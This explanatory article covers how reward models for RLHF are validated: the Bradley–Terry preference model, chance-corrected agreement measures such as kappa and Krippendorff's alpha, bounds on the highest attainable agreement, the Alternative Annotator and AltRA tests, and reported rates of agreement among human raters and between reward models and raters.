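# How reward models are validated against human rater agreement and internal consistency

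## What is a reward model, and what does validating one involve?

A reward model is a program that estimates how good people would find a response to a given prompt. It is usually a language model adapted for scoring. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models, and sometimes to grade them. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of response that score highly. Validating a reward model means finding out whether its scores can be trusted for these uses.

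People could in principle provide the scores directly, but this is hard to do during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. One training run then needed scores for 256,000 new responses. The contractors had probably read a similar number already, since each ranking covered four to nine responses, but timing adds a further difficulty. The model writes the new responses during training, in batches of 512, and each batch must be scored before the next update to the model. A second run produces different responses, so the raters would have to start again. When training requires millions of scores, having people rate every response is not feasible. OpenAI instead trained one reward model on the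 contractors' rankings and used it for InstructGPT models of every size.

### From preference pair to policy

The InstructGPT procedure became the standard template. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several responses to each of a larger set of prompts, and contractors ranked the responses to each prompt. The basic unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the rater preferred. A ranking of four responses contains six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

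Next the team trained the reward model to reproduce those labels. In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and only the reward model scored the responses. Training raised the policy's average score minus a penalty that grew as the policy's word probabilities moved away from those of the model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without a constraint like this, a policy can drift towards responses that score well but that people dislike, a failure called over-optimisation.

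Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The policy's probabilities then define a reward for each response, so it still matters whether the learned reward matches human judgment.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A rater's label says which response won. It does not say by how much, and a reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

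$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose one response scores 2.4 and the other 1.4. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, of raters will prefer the higher-scored response. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%.

Training uses the formula to fit the scores to raters' choices. For each pair, the loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the response that scores 1.0 higher, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure adjusts the network more strongly to close or reverse the gap. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

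Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 73%. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. So a poem that scores 5 is not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 3, because the raters never compared the two. Scores also have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

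This limit comes from how developers collect the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows raters to compare responses to different prompts, and argues that such comparisons could even yield cleaner labels, since the gaps in quality would tend to be larger. But in ordinary preference data, raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their judgments don't directly support comparing scores across prompts.

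The formula also makes assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), they depend on a single score for each response, only the gap between scores matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who the rater is. The guide says that these assumptions often fail in practice. Because the formula ignores who the rater is, a prediction of 73% fits a population in which every rater picks the first response about three times in four as well as one in which 73% of raters always pick it and 27% never do. The formula gives both populations the same score, even though the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what people value.

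*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces where such assumptions came from. It starts with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good or an evil together with its probability, and goes on to Jeremy Bentham's idea that everything in life could be weighed on a common scale of pleasure and pain. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, a single numerical utility can represent them. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control theory, where an engineer can state the goal outright, such as using the least energy. RLHF inherits from the first tradition the premise that preferences exist and that numbers can capture them, and from the second the premise that a higher reward means better behaviour.

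Lambert and colleagues separate these stated premises from assumptions that practitioners rarely defend, such as that one model can represent many people by pooling their choices, or that changes in a person's preferences over time matter little. Their history shows that representing preferences with a single number is a modelling choice, so a reward model can fit its training formula well and still misrepresent the people whose choices it was trained on. It does not prove any of the premises or assumptions false, and Bradley–Terry is often useful even though it is a rough model.

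### Scalar and generative reward models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which take one prompt and one response and return one number. *RRC* (2026) calls them discriminative and explains that developers usually build one by taking a trained language model and adding a layer that converts its final internal representation into a score. Comparing two responses means scoring each separately and checking which score is higher.

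A generative reward model gives its verdict in text. Developers typically show it a prompt with two responses and ask which is better, and the model often writes out its reasoning before answering. Many papers call such a model a large language model (LLM) judge. *RightDiff* (2026) uses "judge" only for off-the-shelf language models with no training for the task, and "generative reward model" for those that write a judgment before stating a preference. The same checks apply to both.

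The design affects what can go wrong. A scalar model scores each response separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect the scores, and its rankings for a given prompt cannot be circular. A generative model that compares two responses at a time can have both problems. It may also give different answers when the same comparison is repeated, because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

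For either kind, the most common measure of quality is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher or, if it is generative, names that response as the better one. Developers compute it on pairs held out from training. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose labels had been used in training and 69.6% for the group left out. Guessing would score 50%, and since raters disagree with one another, no model could reach 100%. The next section covers how to correct for chance and where the agreement ceiling lies.

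Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two responses' scores. A model that scores the right response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher, although the formula gives a probability near one half for the first gap and near one for the second.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a good instrument needs reliability and validity. Reliability means that it gives the same result on repetition, and validity means that it measures what its users intend it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is reliable, even though every reading is wrong.

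A constant error like that would do no harm in a reward model, because only the differences between scores matter, but errors that vary from one response to the next are dangerous. For example, a model that awards extra points for length will do so every time, so scoring the same responses again won't reveal the error.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, applied the terms validity and reliability to LLM judges and argued that both must be assessed in the context where the judge will be used. Developers run two kinds of check. One compares the model's verdicts with those of human raters. The other tests internal consistency, meaning whether the model gives the same verdict when the input is repeated, reworded or reordered, and whether its separate verdicts are compatible with each other. Consistency checks are cheap because they need no new human labels.

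Consistency does not imply agreement with human raters. A judge that gave every response a 70 would be perfectly consistent, however much the human ratings varied. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 none. The more consistent model also scored responses 23 points too high on average. A constant offset would not have lowered its correlation, but it also ordered the responses poorly. The study is small, both judges are weak by current standards, and the responses came from a very weak model, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges of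 2026.

Stronger models are also sometimes consistent without agreeing with people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges on text and images with methods from educational testing. On the image tasks, they estimated that at least 80% of the variation in the judges' quality estimates reflected real differences between the items rather than measurement error. Yet the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores was close to zero, so the judges were apparently ordering the images by something other than what people were rating. The same judges were also very sensitive to small changes in the wording of the instructions, so they were consistent only under a fixed prompt.

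*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds two requirements that repeating a judgment cannot test. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning, and change it when a small edit alters that meaning. Across seven judges, the score was 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second.

Agreement does not imply consistency either. Suppose a generative reward model picks the right response on 60% of pairs regardless of order, and picks whichever response comes first on the other 40%. If the order is random, it will be right on half of those by luck, so its pairwise accuracy will be 80% even though its verdict depends on order for 40% of pairs. Inconsistency does limit agreement, since a model that gives opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong once, but a test that shows each pair only once will not reveal it. For this reason, Choi and colleagues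 test consistency first and interpret the comparison with humans only for judges that pass. In a related complaint in 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that the usual test was agreement with held-out data, which is unlikely to expose conflicts between the people who labelled the data. They called for more tests of whether scores stay the same when a change of wording preserves the meaning.

Agreement with raters is evidence of validity only to the extent that the raters' judgments are what the developer meant to capture. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

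### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Before RLHF was applied to language models, machine translation researchers already had to check whether their evaluation metrics, which automatically score the quality of a text, matched human judgment. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics and reward models do the same job. Both score generated text as a substitute for human judgment, though a reward model's score is used for training rather than for reporting results. Both can also favor features that correlate with quality without being part of it, such as length or a confident tone, so they share the same validation problem.

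Yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed between them, though the count is rough because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts. He also tested a claim by researchers who had built a benchmark for reward models. They had concluded that hard translation comparisons required more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran one that was three years old and tiny by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. On translations into English, it did clearly worse than GPT-4o. The result shows that the benchmark's makers had left out an obvious baseline, though not that old metrics are better in general.

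His second experiment concerns whether summaries are faithful to their source articles. Two 2025 language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on only 73%. Yet both models matched the human labels less closely than a dedicated metric trained on similar data. Agreement between two judges can therefore come from shared habits as easily as from a shared understanding of the task.

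Researchers who study evaluation metrics call the validation of a metric "meta-evaluation", and Gehrmann would like reward-model researchers to borrow some of their practices. One is to check calibration, meaning whether the size of a score gap predicts what share of raters prefer the higher-scored response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 73% of raters should prefer it when the gap is 1.0. Benchmarks that report only accuracy don't show whether this is true.

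He does not want the fields to merge, because metrics and reward models differ in what they score. A metric usually scores texts that nobody wrote to score well on it, whereas a reward model scores responses from a policy that is trained to raise that score. As training proceeds, those responses become less like the ones on which the reward model was checked.

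## How is agreement measured, and what is the highest score a model could get?

A reward model's pairwise accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing and a perfect model would each score. Statisticians have several ways to correct for guessing. A short derivation gives the perfect model's score, which depends on whether raters disagree a little on every pair or a lot on some of them.

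### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Pairwise accuracy is percent agreement with the reward model as one of the two raters. Percent agreement gives full credit for matches that happen by chance. Two people who chose between responses by tossing coins would agree on about half of the pairs, and two people who labeled nearly every item "safe" would agree on almost all of them.

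The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but handed out the labels at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of preference pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first response on a quarter of the pairs and both pick the second on another quarter, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.5. Kappa is then $(0.73 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.46$, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to complete agreement. Whenever both raters pick each response half the time, kappa equals $2p_o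 - 1$, where $p_o$ is the proportion of pairs they agree on.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, handles larger panels. It requires the same number of labels on every item, but different people may supply them. Agreement on each item is the share of rater pairs who chose the same label. If five raters split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 60%. The average across items replaces $p_o$, and the combined label frequencies of all raters determine $p_e$.

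Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows gaps in the data and different numbers of labels per item, so it suits preference datasets in which hundreds of people each label a few pairs. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale counts less than a 1 against a 5. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that for plain categories with a fixed number of raters and no gaps, alpha and kappa differ only by a small-sample correction. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients such as alpha may suit many language tasks better than kappa, though their values are even harder to interpret.

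Chance correction is especially useful when raters can answer "tie", because raters who often say "tie" will often match by chance. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer, with ties allowed, and therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. The average kappa between two models was about 0.4.

### The prevalence effect

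If two raters check 1,000 outputs for safety, and each labels 950 safe and 50 unsafe, they might agree on 920. Their 92% agreement is far higher than the 73% above. But chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is only $(0.92 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about 0.16.

Kappa tends to fall when one label dominates, even if the raters rarely disagree. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for raters of various accuracies and finds that the effect becomes evident once prevalence passes about 60%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case with high agreement and a negative kappa. In the safety example, if the two raters never flag the same output, they still agree on 90% of outputs, but kappa is −0.05.

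Some statisticians regard this as a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes Kilem Gwet's objection that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although most were presumably not guesses. His alternative coefficient, AC1, puts chance agreement in the safety example at only 0.095, which gives a score of 0.91.

There is a good case for kappa here, though, because anyone collecting safety labels mainly wants to know which outputs are unsafe, and these raters mostly disagree about that. Each rater flagged 50 outputs, but they agreed on only 10 of them, when chance would have produced two or three. The kappa of 0.16 reflects this disagreement, whereas AC1 would still be 0.89 if each rater had flagged 50 outputs and none were the same.

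The critics have a stronger case when kappa is used to compare datasets. Raters who are right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe outputs, and who make their mistakes independently, have a kappa of 0.64 if half the outputs are unsafe but 0.25 if only 5% are. A low kappa can therefore reflect poor raters or a lopsided sample. Switching to AC1 creates a different problem, because its values can't be compared with kappa's or interpreted on the usual verbal scale for kappa, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. Publishing the label frequencies and the agreement on each label alongside any coefficient is more informative.

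The problem is small for preference pairs, because shuffling the order of the responses balances the labels. It is larger for safety labels and for quality ratings that cluster at the top of the scale.

### Deriving the agreement ceiling

Suppose a test set of preference pairs has no ties and contains one randomly drawn rater's label for each pair. On each pair, some share $q$ of the rater population would give the majority label, with $q$ between 0.5 and 1. A model that always gives the majority label will match the drawn rater with probability $q$, and no model that sees only the pair can do better. The agreement ceiling is therefore the average of $q$ over all pairs. Developers seldom know $q$, and usually know at most $A$, the rate at which two raters agree.

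The easiest case is one in which $q$ has the same value $p$ on every pair. Two raters agree if both give the majority label or both give the other one, so

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{and hence}\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For $A = 0.73$, $p$ is about 0.84. A model that always predicts the majority label would therefore agree with an individual rater about 84% of the time. This is higher than the 73% agreement between two raters because a single rater sometimes gives the minority label.

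Now suppose the raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. They still agree on 73% of pairs, the unanimous ones plus half of the rest. The evenly split pairs have no majority to predict, so the best possible model gets only half of those right and also scores 73%, which is 11 points below the previous ceiling.

These two cases are the extremes. To see why, let $d = 2q - 1$ be the margin by which the majority wins on a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Averaging over pairs, agreement is $(1 + \overline{d^2})/2$ and the ceiling is $(1 + \overline{d})/2$. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the ceiling is at least $A$. And the average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, so

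$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

| Agreement between two raters | Kappa, if labels are balanced | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 70% | 82% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 90% | 95% |

Real datasets probably fall inside the range, because some items are much harder than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with one held-out human coder at a time, on texts from social-science studies. In the studies with more reliable coders, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. Suppose 95% of raters back the majority label on half the pairs and 65% back it on the other half. Two raters would then agree on 72.5% of pairs, and a model could score at most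 80%.

Estimating the ceiling more precisely requires several labels per pair, and even then a naive calculation gives too high a figure. If the population splits evenly on a pair, three raters will still split two to one or three to none, so the majority's share averages 75% when the true figure is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which converts raters' disagreement about emotions into a limit on accuracy, identifies the same kind of small-sample bias and tries to remove it.

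A reward model that matches the human agreement rate may or may not have room to improve. If the raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, a model that scores 73% picks the minority answer on about one pair in six. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 73% is the highest possible score.

The derivation assumes that both raters are drawn at random from the population that labeled the test set, and that they label independently. It also assumes that the model has no information about who the rater is, since a model given each rater's habits could beat the ceiling. Finally, each test label must come from a single rater. If each label is instead the majority vote of three people who each give the population's majority answer 84% of the time, a perfect model scores 93%, and with five people it scores 97%. So when a paper compares a model's accuracy on majority-vote labels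 with the agreement rate between individual raters, the two numbers have different ceilings.

Small test sets also make scores harder to interpret. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses a case in which models scored 67% and humans 57% on uncertain labels, by F1, a measure related to accuracy. It calculates that when the expected accuracy is 60%, a test of 100 items will produce a score between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time, so a ten-point lead could easily be luck. Some of the lead could also be real, because if 60% of raters back the majority label on every item, a perfect predictor should score 60% and another rater from the same pool only 52%.

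Agreement between raters limits how often they can be right, as well as how well a model can predict them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that raters' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two raters who are both right must agree, so frequent disagreement rules out high accuracy. The average includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, but this matters little in a large pool. In a large pool, 73% agreement means that the raters are right at most about 85% of the time on average. They could be right far less often, because people can also agree on a wrong answer.

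### Split-half reliability

Ai and colleagues report a human reliability of about 0.97 for their advertising benchmark. The figure comes from a split-half test, in which the researcher divides the data at random into two halves, computes the same summary from each and correlates the results. It therefore measures how consistent the summary is across the halves, not how often individual raters agree. Because each half has only half the data, the correlation $\rho$ understates the reliability of the full dataset. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by raising $\rho$ to $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.94, for example, becomes 0.97.

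An average over many judgments can be very stable even when individuals often disagree, because their differences largely cancel out. Suppose 55% of people prefer one design to another. Two people picked at random will agree only 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But if a researcher splits 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000, both groups will almost certainly favour the same design, with shares close to 55%.

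In LLMAdBench, twelve students and researchers compared pairs of answers with the advertisement in different positions (before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it). Each of the 258 conversations had six pairs of positions, giving 1,548 comparisons with the advertisement marked as sponsored and another 1,548 without the mark. The team randomly split the conversations in half 100 times, each time fitting a Bradley–Terry model with ties to each half and correlating the two sets of four position scores. The corrected reliability of overall preference was 0.975 for marked advertisements and 0.966 for unmarked ones.

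Ai and colleagues state that these figures don't define a ceiling on human performance. The correlation compares four averages, each based on hundreds of judgments. The dataset's 18,576 judgments include only one per question for each comparison, so nobody can calculate from them how often two raters agree. Because the team split the conversations rather than the raters, the same people could contribute to both halves, so the test is weak evidence about what a different group of twelve raters would prefer.

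The 0.97 figure therefore shouldn't be compared with the best untrained models' accuracy, which was 48% for marked advertisements and 50% for unmarked ones, with three answers to choose from. A small model that the team trained on part of the data reached 56% on unmarked advertisements, which suggests that the highest possible accuracy on them is at least about 56%, but we can't tell from the data how much higher it is.

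The stable human averages can still be compared with a model's. The scores of the four positions add up to one. For marked advertisements, the human raters gave the end position 0.364, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.846. Because the human averages are so stable, sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

*UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did use agreement between split halves of the voters as a ceiling. Its system predicts which of two street photographs people will find safer, livelier, more beautiful and so on. For each pair of photographs with at least two votes, the researchers divided the voters into two groups and compared the groups' majority labels. The labels matched 83.5% of the time, averaged over six qualities. On safety, they matched 81.6% of the time and the system's accuracy was 81.8%, and the paper concludes that this category is "fully solved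 within the noise margin".

That conclusion doesn't follow. When a pair has only two votes, each "group" is one person, so the calculation gives the agreement between two individuals. By the derivation above, that is the lowest possible ceiling. If most pairs were like this, the real ceiling could be as high as about 90%. The system's score also comes from only 49 test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 69.4% to 91.8%.

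The system's score and the human figure may not cover the same labels. The system's score leaves out pairs that people called equal. Zhang and colleagues give a kappa of 0.674 for the voters, which implies chance agreement of about 44%. With only two labels and two similar groups, chance agreement couldn't be below 50%, so the human figure seems to include a third label. In the paper's main results, the system scores 76.9% on safety when the "equal" pairs are included.

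### The Alternative Annotator Test

Because the ceiling is so hard to estimate, another approach is to test whether the model rates as well as one more human rater would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three human raters who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

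1. Set one rater aside. On each item, measure how closely the model's label matches those of the remaining raters, and do the same for the excluded rater. For categories, this is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label.
2. Count the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the excluded rater does. This is the model's advantage probability. Compute the excluded rater's in the same way, so that ties count for both.
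3. Test whether the model's probability is higher than the rater's minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, for the lower cost of the model. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The usual choice is a paired t-test.
4. Repeat for every rater, and correct for having run several tests. The recommended correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%.
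5. The model passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

Suppose a model and an expert do equally well on 70 of 100 items, the model does better on 14 and the expert does better on 16. Their advantage probabilities are then 0.84 and 0.86. With an allowance of 0.2, the model beats the expert, with a p-value below 0.001 before the correction. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.07 and the model loses. The result depends heavily on the allowance, which the researcher picks. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, four models passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset when it was below 0.05. Giving the model the largest allowance against the best raters also seems a little odd, although the reasoning is that experts cost the most to hire.

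The test does avoid the problem of the unknown ceiling. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels the ideal judge always predicts the raters' majority vote and has an average advantage probability of exactly 1, however much the raters disagree.

They tested six models, the strongest of which dated from 2024, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to reward modelling, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority label on 68% of items, slightly more than the 66% on which two experts agreed. Majority labels are easier to match than individual ones, so exceeding the human agreement rate does not mean it was as good as an expert. The comparison is also noisy, because MT-Bench items had only about two expert labels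 each, which often left only one remaining rater to compare against.

This test, like kappa, can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In a dataset of rated summaries, human raters gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Only the small model Mistral-7B gave the top score about as often. It was also the only model to pass on factual consistency without examples in its prompt, even though its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with the humans'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. A model can also pass by outdoing people who label carelessly, so they ask researchers to publish the raters' agreement with each other and to use a smaller allowance when it is low.

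### AltRA-Test

Preference datasets often can't meet the requirement that the same people label every item, because many raters each contribute a few judgments. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected didn't meet this requirement. Their version of the test works with any dataset that has at least three human labels per item, even if different people label different items.

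The test draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaces one of the three on each item with the model's label and computes alpha again. If the model captures what the raters have in common, alpha should hold steady or rise. Alpha may fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement, which is one minus the all-human alpha. The test repeats this procedure several hundred times, and the model passes if the fall stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

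In MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, human alpha is 0.28, so disagreement is 0.72 and alpha is allowed to fall by about 0.07. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel, alpha rose to 0.33. When human alpha is 0.90, the allowed fall is only 0.01. Because the limit depends on how much the human raters disagree, nobody has to classify them as experts or crowd workers.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised alpha, as one would expect if it gives the majority answer more reliably than a typical rater. The best evidence that the test works comes from photographs with known correct labels. On these, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed,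 and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But judging chatbot responses is very different from recognising objects in photographs, and has no such answer key.

Passing the test means little when the raters hardly agree among themselves. If human labels are close to random, replacing one with another random label doesn't lower agreement, and the test permits the largest fall in agreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which for balanced pairs means that two raters agree about 60% of the time. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, mainly images, video and speech, had an alpha below 0.2.

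A model can also pass for the whole pool of raters but fail for some groups within it. On a dataset of conversations rated for safety, four models passed overall. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. For studies where the variety of opinion matters, they offer a stricter version that also fails a model for making the labels more uniform than the humans did.

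Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the raters. If the raters and the model all favour longer answers regardless of quality, adding the model to the panel will not lower alpha.

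## How often do raters agree, and do reward models match them as well?

Few developers run tests like these two. Most publish how often raters agree with each other and how often the reward model agrees with raters, and many publish only the second. In studies that measured both, the two rates are usually within about five percentage points of each other. Since 2020, raters have agreed with each other on roughly 60% to 80% of preference pairs, depending on the task. Some recent reward models match human choices more than 80% of the time, but the tests used did not include a rater agreement rate for comparison.

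### Early figures, 2020 to 2022

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used much the same method as InstructGPT to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They hired contractors to choose the better of two summaries, trained them on examples, and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. When calculating agreement, they excluded comparisons on which either person had no preference.

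On pairs of summaries from one small model, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. With standard errors of two and four points, that gap may be due to chance. Over the whole training set, contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement among researchers was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person, and about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed.

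Where enough people had labelled the same comparison, the team also took the majority label of three contractors, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This increase helps to estimate the agreement ceiling, which the formula in the previous section puts between 72% and 83% for raters who agree 72% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which raters split evenly, the ceiling would be 72%, and a majority of three would match a researcher no more often than one contractor does. If every pair divided the raters in the same proportion, the ceiling would be 83%, and the majority would match about 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to the second case, so the ceiling for these summaries was probably nearer 83% than 72%. This estimate is rough because it treats the researchers as ordinary members of the rater pool.

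Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model only on Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with the contractors 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the contractors agreed with each other (66.9%). A reward model about a fifth of the size agreed with them 62.4% of the time. On Reddit posts, accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the training data and 1.8 points with each doubling of the model's size, which suggested that a larger model could exceed the rate of agreement between two people.

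InstructGPT covered a much wider range of requests, but its raters agreed about as often. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who labelled none of that data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

The reward models' 72.4% accuracy on familiar raters was therefore almost identical to the raters' agreement with each other. Accuracy was about three points lower on held-out members of the same team, so the models had apparently learned some habits of particular raters. The drop is small, but all the contractors worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would predict the judgments of people outside the project.

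*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares the choices of Anthropic's researchers, its crowdworkers and its reward model on 320 samples. Agreement was highest between the reward model and the crowdworkers, whose choices it had been trained to predict. So when developers and raters disagree, a reward model can score well by matching the raters' choices.

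The same paper reports that reward models scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while Google researchers had found a mean human score of 75%. A model can therefore beat the average person at predicting a fixed set of answers, but these models still made serious mistakes. On one pair of responses written entirely by people, they strongly preferred the worse one, which contained subtle inaccuracies.

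### Agreement by task and language

Agreement among raters varies widely by task. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four labels on each of 1,752 pairs of responses, covering 11 kinds of task. Their 16 raters were native English speakers with university degrees who had passed a qualifying test. They could call a pair a tie, and did so 4.9% of the time. The researchers measured human agreement by comparing each label with the most common label among the other three. Agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% for open questions, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, to 74.3% for reasoning about numerical data.

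Lyu and colleagues gave four LLM judges the same test. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, matched the raters 66.2% of the time, just below the human figure. It did better than people on summaries (68.0% against 63.4%) but worse on two tasks where there was usually an answer to check: questions about a supplied passage (64.8% against 71.9%) and numerical reasoning (66.8% against 74.3%). When the researchers also showed it an answer written by a person, its scores on those two tasks rose to 73.0% and 73.8%, and its overall score rose to 67.9%. They reached 69.4% by using the best method for each task, but this is probably a little too high because they chose the methods on the same pairs they used for the final score.

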